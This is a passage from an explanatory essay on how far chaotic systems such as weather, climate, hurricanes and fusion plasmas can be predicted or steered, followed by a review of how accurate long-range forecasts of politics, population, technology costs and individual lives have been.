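If β is zero, every hundredfold reduction in the error adds 6.6 days. If β is 0.0005, the first hundredfold reduction adds almost four days, and removing all the remaining error adds less than five hours. Zhang and colleagues similarly found, with their own fitted values, that after a tenfold reduction in the error, any further improvement would add only hours or even minutes.

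The horizon also depends on the size of the weather feature. Zhang and his colleagues estimated it at less than 3 days for features under 200 kilometres across, less than 5 days for those under 400 kilometres and less than 10 days for those under 1,000 kilometres. Zhang told Penn State, his university, that they believed they had found the ultimate limit, which was about two weeks on average.

This is strong evidence about the models but weaker evidence about the atmosphere, because each experiment compares a model with itself and so depends on how accurately that model represents the growth of errors. A second model with boxes 3 kilometres wide gave similar results, but Zhang and colleagues had the resources to run only one pair of forecasts with it. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) records that two other meteorologists, Žagar and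 Szunyogh, questioned both the method and the experiments. Zhang and colleagues say that better models could change the estimate, though they expect small-scale errors to grow faster in finer models, which would shorten the horizon.

Other methods give somewhat longer limits. Vonich and Hakim cite simulations in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts removes some of the random error, and one study found that such averages had some skill up to about 23 days.

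### Finding the right starting point afterwards

Vonich and Hakim approached the question from the other direction. They asked whether any starting state would have produced a good forecast a month ahead. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses its own output to predict the next six hours. For midnight and noon (universal time) on every day of 2020, 732 starting times in all, they did the following:

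1. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the weather at that time and compared it with the weather that followed.
2. They calculated how a small change in each starting value would have affected the error, and adjusted all the values slightly to reduce it.
3. They repeated this many times for a two-day forecast, then lengthened the forecast by three days and continued.

Adjusting the starting states to fit 14 days of weather reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent. The smallest reduction was 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed detectable skill for 33.

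None of these was a forecast in the ordinary sense, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the starting states. The doubling map shows why hindsight matters. Suppose someone tosses a coin thirty times and writes the results as binary digits, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. If the map starts from the number with those digits, it reproduces all thirty tosses, one per step. So a perfect starting number exists for any series of tosses, even though nobody could have predicted any of them.

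GraphCast had much less freedom to fit the results than this. The number of starting values that Vonich and Hakim could adjust was only about 1.6 percent of the number of values they had to match, and the adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the weather. So the experiment shows that some GraphCast paths stay close to the real weather for about a month, but not that anyone could find such a path in advance.

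The apparent skill beyond two weeks also depends on how much of the later weather the method used. The 27.5 days of useful skill all fall within the 32 days of weather that the method was fitted to. In the forecasts fitted to only 14 days, some improvement lasted until about day 30. But a forecast that still closely matches the weather on day 14 is much like an ordinary forecast that starts on day 14, so we would expect about two more weeks of skill.

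Some of the adjustments probably corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the estimated weather. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. At four days, the error fell by 62 percent in GraphCast but by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather was at a slight disadvantage because it accepts only one of the two starting states that GraphCast uses. The 21 percent reduction suggests that at least part of the improvement came from a better description of the atmosphere.

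The average adjustment reduced errors by only 1 to 2 percent, so forecasters would gain little by applying it every day. It strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that the standard estimates understate this circulation. Most of the improvement came from adjustments that were each specific to one moment. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such adjustments in real time remains an open problem.

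They nevertheless think the most natural explanation of their results is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least a month. On this view, small-scale errors grow quickly but affect the large patterns only weakly, and forecasts fail mainly because of errors that cover large areas from the start. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had found some support for part of this in simulations of two winter storms, where most of the initial uncertainty was in the largest patterns. Since these patterns contain much more energy than small eddies, a tiny percentage error in them can harm a forecast as much as getting the eddies completely wrong. But this only explains what limits forecasts now, and small-scale errors could still set a limit if forecasters removed the large-scale ones.

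### AI models and the missing butterfly

GraphCast may be poor evidence on this question, because AI weather models seem not to reproduce the disputed process, the rapid growth of small errors. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig reduced the usual uncertainty about the weather at the start of a forecast a thousandfold. Lorenz's argument implies that the remaining small-scale errors should then grow very fast. According to Palmer, they did so in a physics-based model, and more dramatically when the model had a finer grid. The rapid growth never appeared in Pangu-Weather, an AI model. Palmer suggests that the model could not have learned it, because the smallest-scale errors in its training data were already about as large as they could be.

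In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trace the problem to coarse-graining of the training data, which describe the weather at intervals of hours and on a grid too coarse to show individual clouds. To test this explanation, they used a simplified system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained twelve neural networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail.

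The networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. The network given every variable at every step showed rapid error growth much like the real system's, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. In the network with the least detail, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of their true rate. Less detail improved the forecasts because the networks could learn the average effect of the fast variables without reproducing the errors those variables magnify.

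They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at a time. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the 1-hour version did so for only 2.0 days. Small errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour version, at a rate closer to that of a physics-based model.

The fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days could also be due to the 1-hour version being run on its own output 24 times as often, since each run can add new errors. This version also produces small-scale variation that is barely present in its training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it shows the real butterfly effect, and they note that, unlike errors in physics-based models, its errors do not begin mainly where it is raining. The experiment with twelve networks is better evidence for their explanation, because it varied only the training data and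 the true system was available for comparison.

They also trained AI models to run the weather backwards. One network made useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. A second network of the same design, trained on the same data in reverse order, made useful "backcasts" up to 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based models cannot do this, because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and reversing those processes makes small errors grow explosively. If a network can learn to do it, the training data must leave out much of what makes the atmosphere irreversible. The forecasting network learned from the same data, so its slow error growth is poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere.

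These tests mostly used models that make a single forecast, but newer AI models produce a range of possible outcomes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these newer models with the European centre's physics-based one. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as Lorenz's argument requires. But the paper concludes that the models do poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of errors at small scales.

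Their evidence for this last point is limited. They tested only one starting date, and in three of the models the errors at scales of about 400 kilometres were already near their maximum at the first step, so they could not grow rapidly. Only NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with machine learning, started with much smaller errors at that scale, and it did not show the expected increase. Its coarse grid and the filtering of its smallest features may be responsible.

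### How much of the limit is in dispute

Everyone in this debate accepts that nearly identical states of the atmosphere soon become very different. GraphCast itself is chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim gave it pairs of almost identical starting states, the differences doubled about once a day after the first few days. Lorenz (1975) said that the theory guarantees that predictability will eventually be lost, but not how quickly. Meteorologists disagree about how long the loss takes and about whether errors from the smallest scales set a limit that no improvement in large-scale measurement could extend.

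The answer could make a difference of several days or even weeks in how early people are warned of a storm, but it matters much less over centuries. If large-scale weather were predictable for 33 days, a century would still be more than 1,100 times as long. Even if Lorenz's 1969 argument turned out to be wrong, ordinary exponential growth of errors would still prevent anyone from forecasting the weather on a particular day that far ahead.

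The history of forecasting also shows that ignorance and nature can limit prediction at the same time. Better instruments and computers added three days of useful skill in thirty years, so ignorance accounted for much of the old limit. But the gains came slowly and required enormous improvements in satellites and computing power, as we would expect from Heninger and Johnson's argument about diminishing returns.

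### Why climate is more predictable than weather

A climate projection estimates how the statistics of the weather will change if outside conditions change, for example if the air contains more carbon dioxide. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that this is different from extending a weather forecast by several decades.

Some of these statistics are predictable because errors in them shrink. Let T be the planet's average warming, F the extra heat that added carbon dioxide traps, and b the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. If C is the amount of heat needed to warm the planet's surface by one degree, then

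C dT/dt = F − bT.

The warming stops when the planet loses as much extra heat as the carbon dioxide traps, which happens when T = F/b. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, F is about 3.9 watts per square metre. If b is about 1.3, the planet eventually warms by about 3 degrees. Values of b between 1 and 2 give roughly the range of 2 to 4 degrees that climate scientists expect.

Now suppose that two copies of the Earth have the same carbon dioxide but different weather, and that one is warmer by an amount d. The warmer one loses more heat, so after a time t the difference is only

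d e^(−bt/C).

The difference in average temperature between the two planets shrinks over time, whereas the error in a weather forecast grows by a factor of e^(λt). If only the top hundred metres of the ocean took part, the difference would fall by almost two-thirds in about seven years. The deep ocean makes the real process slower and less regular, but the two planets would still end up with nearly the same average temperature, with unrelated daily weather.

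Averaging also helps with local forecasts. If a city's average January temperature varies by about 2 degrees from one year to the next, the average over thirty independent Januaries varies by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 degrees. A forecaster can therefore detect and predict a change of one degree in the thirty-year average without being able to predict any single January. Lorenz noticed that some statistical quantities in his 28-variable model also seemed to remain predictable after the detailed wind pattern no longer was.

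No one can yet observe a climate with twice as much carbon dioxide, and Beucler and colleagues think AI models are unlikely to learn how the climate would respond from past observations alone. Climate forecasters need physical laws that still apply under the new conditions, and they need to know what those conditions will be. We can safely predict that July will be warmer than January in London in the year 3000, because that depends on the Earth's tilt and orbit. How warm either month will be depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people decide to add or remove before then, which forecasters cannot calculate from the Earth's energy balance.

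## Whether chaotic systems can be steered in practice

Engineers have steered a few chaotic systems outside the laboratory. One of the first was the path of ISEE-3, a spacecraft NASA launched in 1978 to study the solar wind. It orbited a point 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where the combined gravity of the Earth and the Sun lets a spacecraft keep pace with the Earth. Orbits around this point are unstable, and a small deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 23 days. At that rate, an error of one metre would become almost 8,000 kilometres within a year, so controllers had to fire the thrusters from time to time to keep ISEE-3 in its orbit.

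In 1982 NASA used the same instability to send ISEE-3 towards the comet Giacobini-Zinner. Robert Farquhar, who had planned the spacecraft's orbit, wanted it to visit the comet, although nobody had designed it for that. A firing that changed its speed by only a few metres per second started it on its way. After more small firings and five passes by the Moon, the last about 120 kilometres above the surface, it left the neighbourhood of the Earth. In September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to fly through a comet's tail.

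This chaotic system was unusually easy to steer. Six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, describe a spacecraft's motion, and radio tracking measures them well. Errors took about 16 days to double, so the controllers had time to see the effect of one firing before planning the next.

A controller has far less time to act in a tokamak, the fusion machine that Gwern used as an example. Most modern tokamaks stretch the plasma vertically, which improves its performance but makes it unstable. If the plasma drifts upwards, magnetic forces pull it further up, and it hits the wall within milliseconds. Sensors detect the drift, and a computer adjusts magnetic coils to push the plasma back. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to set the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times a second. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST kept a plasma going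 for 22 minutes.

These controllers hold the plasma's position, shape and current. They do not direct the turbulence inside it, which keeps carrying heat outwards, and plasmas still sometimes escape suddenly. The vertical drift is also an ordinary instability, like that of a broom balanced on a hand, rather than chaos. So tokamaks show that fast feedback can control a few broad features of a turbulent system, but nobody has steered the turbulence in detail.

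### Seeding clouds and hurricanes

Attempts to control the weather have been much less successful. After the Second World War, Irving Langmuir and his colleagues at General Electric tried to make rain by seeding clouds with particles such as silver iodide, on which ice or water can form. AIP reports that commercial cloud seeders soon made even bolder claims than Langmuir's, and that by the early 1970s the US government was spending more than $20 million a year on weather modification. Its research programmes often seemed close to convincing results but never produced them.

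The most ambitious of these efforts tried to weaken hurricanes. As Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) recount in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, an aircraft carrying eight canisters of silver iodide flew into Hurricane Esther on 16 September 1961, and a second aircraft then found that the winds near the centre had lost energy. The US government began Project Stormfury the next year and ran it until 1983.

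A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of tall clouds around the calm centre. The researchers expected silver iodide released just outside this ring to freeze supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point. The freezing would release heat, making the clouds there grow into a new, wider eyewall. The winds would then slow down, as a spinning skater does when she spreads her arms. Aircraft seeded four hurricanes, including Esther, on eight days in total. On four of those days the winds weakened by 10 to 30 percent.

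These results looked promising until researchers observed more unseeded hurricanes. Many of these also formed a second eyewall that replaced the first, and their winds weakened in the same way. Hurricanes also turned out to contain little supercooled water and plenty of natural ice, so the silver iodide had little to freeze.

Eight days of seeding could not have shown whether seeding weakens hurricanes. If a hurricane's winds naturally vary by about 20 percent during the experiment, and seeding weakens them by 10 percent, researchers would need about 63 seeded storms and 63 unseeded ones for a good chance of detecting the effect. A participant in weather modification, quoted by AIP, wrote in 1974 that its effects are "superimposed upon natural processes acting, perhaps indistinguishably, to the same or opposite effect".

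### Control in a simulated world

Researchers can avoid this problem in a simulation by running the same weather with and without the intervention, but they must not give the controller more information than a real one would have. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) designed a test that meets this requirement. They used Lorenz's 1963 model, whose attractor has two wings, and tried to keep the system on one of them.

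1. One run of the model serves as "nature". The controller never sees its exact state.
2. Every eight time steps, the controller receives measurements of nature with random errors added. It combines them with its previous forecasts to estimate the current state.
3. It runs three forecasts from slightly different starting states that all fit the measurements.
4. If any forecast switches to the other wing, the controller compares it with one that stays. The difference between the two gives the direction of the push.
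5. It scales this difference down to a fixed small size and adds it to nature at each of the next seven steps. Then it measures again.

A turn around a wing takes about 75 steps. With forecasts four turns long and pushes of size 0.03 to 0.05, the system stayed on the chosen wing in 37 to 39 of 40 runs. Each run lasted more than a hundred turns, about 27 times as long as each forecast. Forecasts shorter than 2.5 turns rarely worked, because the system takes about 2.3 turns on average to change wings.

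Larger pushes did not always work better. Pushes of 0.02 succeeded in only two of 40 runs, and pushes of 0.5 succeeded in only 21. A push of 0.5 moves the controlled system about as far as it moves by itself in one step, so an unnecessary push can do harm. Small pushes made in response to false alarms were harmless. Many small pushes failed to prevent the switch that had prompted them, but their effects added up, and control became much worse when Miyoshi and Sun left these pushes out.

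A deliberate push and an error in the estimated state grow at the same rate, so a push much smaller than the error makes little difference to the odds before the forecast fails. Miyoshi and Sun stress that a push can be as small as 3 percent of the typical measurement error. But the error in their controller's estimate was about 0.32, and seven pushes of 0.04 or 0.05 add up to roughly the same amount. Their result therefore does not show that an agent can steer with pushes far too small for it to measure.

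### Preventing extreme events

Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used a larger system, with 40 variables that represent weather at 40 places around a circle of latitude. Errors in this system double about every two days. The researchers defined an extreme event as a value so high that it occurs about twice a year, and tried to prevent such events for a simulated century.

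The controller pushed all 40 variables whenever any of ten forecasts predicted an extreme. It prevented nearly all extremes when the forecasts covered at least four days and each push was a little over 8 percent as large as the model's own movement in one step. A four-day forecast, renewed every six hours, was therefore enough to avoid nearly all extremes over a period more than 9,000 times as long as the forecast. Pushes in random directions did not change how often extremes occurred.

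Nobody could push the real atmosphere everywhere at once. When Sun and colleagues limited the controller to pushing at the place where it predicted an extreme, it still prevented more than 60 percent of extremes. When they limited it to one place, chosen at random and fixed for the whole century, it prevented about 20 percent.

*Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options* (Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from pushing one place at a time. Once a forecast predicted an extreme, the controller tested a push at each of the 40 places, using ten forecasts for each, and chose the place where the worst of the ten was mildest. It repeated this every day until the danger had passed. This prevented 94 percent of extremes, and pushing two places at once prevented 99.4 percent. The total effort was up to three times what Sun and colleagues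 had used. When limited to Sun and colleagues' effort, the method prevented only about 45 percent.

Individual interventions could still have erratic results. In one case, increasing the strength of the push from 1.21 to 1.22 greatly changed the highest value the system reached, because the controller then selected different places to push. The method succeeded on average over a thousand simulated years, but no one could guarantee that it would work against a given storm.

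Both experiments used a model whose rules stay the same all year. In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2025) added seasons and random noise to a three-variable model of the jet stream and the large eddies around it. They tried two warning signals, one based on how fast nearby paths were separating and the other on the estimated chance of entering a dangerous pattern. The two signals tended to give warnings at the same times.

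### Weakening a simulated cyclone

In October 2025 Sawada and colleagues reported what they believed was the first test of this kind in a realistic atmospheric model. They simulated a tropical cyclone in a box 2,000 kilometres wide, with a grid spacing of 5 kilometres. One run again stood in for the real atmosphere, and the controller had 100 forecasts.

Their method adapts a standard technique in weather forecasting, which adjusts the estimated state of the atmosphere just enough to agree with a new observation. The controller treats the outcome it wants as if it were an observation from the future, and works out the smallest change to the present that would fit it. For a single quantity, let f be the forecast without a push, r the target, and s the change in the outcome for each unit of push. The controller chooses the push u that minimises

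u²/P + (r − f − su)²/R,

where P measures how much the forecasts' starting values vary and R how large a miss it will tolerate. The best choice is

u = sP(r − f) / (R + s²P).

If the controller tolerates only a small miss, this is close to (r − f)/s, so the push can be small wherever the system is very sensitive. The controller can estimate s without a theory of cyclones by comparing its 100 forecasts to see which differences in the starting conditions go with a weaker storm an hour later.

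The pressure at the cyclone's centre was about 955 hectopascals, and the target was 960. A higher central pressure means a weaker storm, and reaching the target would remove roughly a tenth of the pressure difference between the centre and the surrounding air. The controller could only remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air, within 500 kilometres of the centre. It did so every hour for three days. Sawada and colleagues repeated the experiment with six different limits on the number of places where the controller could remove vapour.

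The storm weakened in five of the six cases, and its maximum wind speed fell substantially. Changes were most effective about 250 kilometres from the centre, where drier air reduced cloud growth in the eyewall and so reduced the heat the clouds released. The storm took longer to weaken when the controller could change fewer places, and under the tightest limit it did not weaken.

Sawada and colleagues estimate that the area treated at any one time could be less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean surface. But the controller still had to remove about 0.5 grams of water vapour from each kilogram of air in a layer 500 metres deep. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. Removing this much corresponds to reducing evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 percent, which films spread on water have achieved only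 under ideal conditions.

They say they aimed to propose a way of searching for interventions, not to show that cyclones are controllable. They simulated one idealised storm and did not estimate how often the method would succeed. The controller used the same model that generated the simulated storm, and every hour it received very accurate measurements from every other grid point. The treated area also moved around the storm, which would be difficult to arrange at sea. They did not compare removing vapour from their chosen places with removing the same amount from random ones, so it is unclear how much of the weakening came from chaos and how much from depriving the storm of fuel.

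Searching for interventions with physics-based models requires a lot of computing. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) proposes using AI weather models, which are much faster. It mentions a Japanese research programme that aims to find ways of making heavy rain less intense by 2050. But AI models may mispredict the effects of very small pushes, because those researchers have tested do not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. A push that looks useless in such a model might work in the atmosphere, or the reverse.

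### Obstacles in the real atmosphere

The atmosphere has far more unstable directions than these models. Lorenz's 1963 model has one and the 40-variable model has 13, while a global weather model has many millions of variables. In a system with N variables, a push in a random direction typically has only about 1/√N of its strength along the direction that matters. That fraction is more than half with three variables but a ten-thousandth with a hundred million, and half the time the push points the wrong way. Better models and faster computers could largely overcome this by finding the right direction. But the data-rate theorem implies that every unstable direction an agent wants to control adds to the measurements it must keep making, however good its theory is.

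These experiments also assume that a better model is available. Sun and colleagues say their approach cannot work if the model fails to predict extremes. More knowledge would help most in improving the model.

More precise measurements of the air would only partly make up for the shortage of actuators, the equipment needed to push on the weather. An average hurricane releases heat at roughly 600 trillion watts, more than 150 times the rate at which the world generates electricity. With those measurements, an agent could use smaller pushes, but it would have to make them earlier, and the prediction horizon limits how early. If errors in large weather systems double every three days, a push grows only about 25-fold in two weeks. Pushes to clouds grow much faster, but forecasts of clouds fail much sooner. The agent would also need equipment wherever the sensitive places were that day.

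Delay matters for the same reason. When Sun and colleagues gave their controller measurements once a day instead of every six hours, the error in its estimate doubled, and it prevented fewer extremes with much more effort. In a system where errors double every two days, they grow by less than a tenth during a six-hour delay. If they double every hour, as they may in a growing thunderstorm, they grow 64-fold during the same delay. Faster sensors and computers can shorten the delay, but aircraft and ships still take time to arrive.

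Once the forecast has failed, nobody can directly check what a push did to the weather. As ThatsMaths points out, the Earth has only one atmosphere, so nobody can see what it would have done undisturbed. A feedback controller can work without this knowledge, because it only has to measure whether a storm is below a set limit, but people need it to tell whether the method works. Fusion researchers can repeat an experiment with the controller switched off. Weather controllers would have to compare many storms instead, which could take centuries for rare disasters. If a certain kind of storm strikes once a century on average, there is a 37 percent chance of a century without one even if nobody intervenes, and it would take about 300 years without one to be 95 percent confident that the intervention had made a difference. A better model would let people rely more on theory, but they still couldn't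 check its predictions against the undisturbed weather.

People also want different weather. AIP recounts that when a community tried to bring on rain, people downwind hired lawyers to argue that it had stolen their rain, and someone shot at a cloud-seeding aircraft. The US military secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to bog down North Vietnamese supplies in mud. The programme failed, but its exposure helped lead to a 1976 international convention against hostile use of such techniques. Miyoshi and Sun acknowledge that even in Lorenz's model, one wing may not be better than the other in every respect.

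In the experiment, only one controller acts on nature. If a deviation doubles at each step and a rival can push just as hard in the other direction, the rival can cancel every correction and the deviation keeps doubling. Chaos makes small pushes effective for both sides, so better knowledge of where to push would make both control and interference easier. That knowledge could also help rivals see what they would gain from an agreement, but they would have trouble enforcing one if nobody could tell a hostile push from ordinary weather.

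## How well long-range forecasts of human affairs have done

A meteorologist learns within days whether a forecast was right, but a 25-year forecast about human affairs can't be checked for 25 years. Many old predictions are also too vague to score. The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but the foundation's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says the results were difficult to learn from, partly because of such vagueness.

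The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gives examples of predictions that are hard to score. A forecast from 1975 said that a satellite network would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, which could mean a gigabit per second on each channel or across the whole network. A forecast from 1980 said that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. That was nearly 5 percent above the United Nations' 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion, so a strict judge would mark it wrong and a lenient one would mark it right. A futurist's share of correct predictions therefore depends heavily on the judge, and also on how many of the predictions were obvious at the time.

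As with the weather, even a clear failure to forecast human affairs may be due to too little data, a poor model or chance. An agent that knew far more could still fail by chance.

### Borders and nuclear weapons

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some of the few long-range political forecasts that anyone can score properly. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analyses forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 others made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock chose these questions because the answers change slowly. A forecaster might know which countries were likely to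 build a bomb within 25 years, even though nobody could expect to name the US president that far ahead.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. For comparison, they scored a rule that gave every case the same probability. That probability was the share of cases in which the event occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

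| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse with time partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, so comparing them with the simple rule's is more informative than looking at the scores alone. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about a third of the rule's at ten years and half at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two-thirds of the rule's at five and ten years but nearly nine-tenths at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage by then.

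A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, compares countries that acquired nuclear weapons with countries that did not. In pairs with one country of each kind, the specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the higher probability to the country that acquired weapons 97 percent of the time, and the generalists' forecasts did so 89 percent of the time. In 1997, one forecaster explained that many states could build a bomb but strong forces deterred them, and that the exceptions to worry about were South Asia and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

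Those three countries account for all the successes in the nuclear forecasts, a very small sample. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that they chose fairly easy questions in a fairly calm period. Their results still show that some people's errors came from ignorance, since specialists did better than well-educated generalists even 25 years ahead. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Perhaps nobody has found the right theory of border changes, or perhaps these changes depend on accidents. The scores are the same either way, so we cannot infer from them how well a far more knowledgeable agent would do.

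### World population

The United Nations has done much better with world population. According to the US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a UN projection from 1958 put the population in 2000 at 6.28 billion, only 3.6 percent too high. The worst projection, from 1968, was 7 percent too high. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares projections since 1968 with newer estimates and finds that most were wrong by 1 or 2 percent and none by more than 5. The two reviews probably give different figures for the worst error because the UN keeps revising its estimates of past populations. Between 1951 and 1996 it changed its estimate of the 1950 population 17 times.

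Projections for single countries were much less accurate. The average error was below 5 percent at five years and grew by about 2.5 percentage points every five years after that, reaching 17 percent at thirty years. World totals are more accurate because errors in different countries partly cancel. If 100 countries of equal size had independent errors of 17 percent, their total would be wrong by about 1.7 percent. Errors in world totals were often larger than that because the countries' errors were not independent. Birth rates fell faster than forecasters expected in several countries at once, so every projection for 2000 was too high.

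Populations also change slowly. In 1998 the World Bank expected about half of the people then alive to still be alive in 2050. A forecaster looking thirty years ahead therefore knows roughly how many middle-aged people there will be, and most of the error is in the numbers of very young and very old people. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN expected 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people aged 80 or over.

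A century after a population forecast, nearly everyone alive will have been born since it was made, and small errors in birth rates can compound over that time. If each generation is 5 percent larger than the last, the population grows by 63 percent in ten generations, whereas it shrinks by 40 percent if each is 5 percent smaller. In 2019 the UN projected a world population of 10.9 billion in 2100, still growing. Three years later, it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s.

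Better data about the present would not help much with such distant forecasts. Errors in the starting population explain at least 60 percent of the bias in five-year projections, but only about 10 percent in thirty-year ones. To forecast better, an agent would mainly need to know how many children people will choose to have. The National Research Council describes one view that these choices are inherently unpredictable and another that demographers only need a better theory. The record of past projections does not show which view is right.

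### The cost of technology

The cost of a technology may fall at a fairly steady rate even if, as Popper argued, nobody can predict future discoveries. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and Japanese beer. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. They then forecast the cost by assuming that the average yearly change in the recent past would continue.

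Suppose a forecaster uses the last m yearly changes to predict the cost τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error in the logarithm, divided by the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first factor allows for the uncertainty in estimating the size of the shocks, and is close to 1 if m is large. In the second factor, the term τ is the accumulated effect of future shocks. The term τ²/m is the effect of estimating the trend from only m observations, since any error in the trend adds to the forecast error each year. If m is 5, the two terms are equal at five years, but at twenty years the second is four times the first.

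Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each using only the five yearly changes before it. The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. One reason is that an unusually good year for a technology is often followed by another, so shocks are not independent. A version of the formula that allows for this fitted the results well.

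They then used it to forecast the price of solar modules, which were \$0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of the price had fallen by about 0.10 a year, with yearly shocks of about 0.15. If the trend continued for the 17 years to 2030, the price would be

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ \$0.15.

To find the uncertainty, the forecaster first calculates

17 + 17²/33 ≈ 25.8.

Allowing for related shocks raises this to about 47, so the typical error in the logarithm is 0.15 × √47, or about 1.03. There is therefore about a two in three chance that the actual price will be between 5 and 42 cents, and about a 5 percent chance that it will be higher in 2030 than it was in 2013.

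More past data would reduce only the τ²/m term, not the error from the accumulated shocks. But these shocks are random only to a forecaster who uses nothing but past prices. Someone who knew about planned factories or a coming silicon shortage might foresee some of them.

Adding data on cumulative production does not seem to improve forecasts much. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this method with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows. The two methods usually made errors of similar size in the same direction. When production grows exponentially, as it often does for a new technology, they make nearly the same predictions.

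The tests probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop.

The method also gives no useful forecast over centuries. For solar modules 200 years ahead, it predicts that the price will fall by a factor of about 500 million, with a typical error of a factor of about 2,200 in either direction. Even that range holds only if the trend never changes, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that such trends may be reasonable approximations only for 50 years or less.

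### Individual lives

Population totals and average costs leave out what happens to any one person. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* reports an attempt to predict this, known as the Fragile Families Challenge. The 2020 paper describes how 160 teams used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables for each family, collected up to the age of nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at fifteen:

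- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- material hardship in the household
- whether the family had been evicted
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The best models explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a benchmark that used four variables.

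The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so teams with very different methods tended to make large errors on the same families. This suggests that a better method would not have helped much with these data. However, 4,000 families may be too few for any method to learn a complicated pattern among 13,000 variables.

The results also cannot show whether missing data or chance limited the predictions. Suppose a teacher starts helping a child at age twelve and the child's grades improve. Data that ended when the child was nine would contain no record of that help. An agent that watched the family every day would notice the help when it began, but to predict it three years earlier, the agent would also have to predict the teacher's actions.

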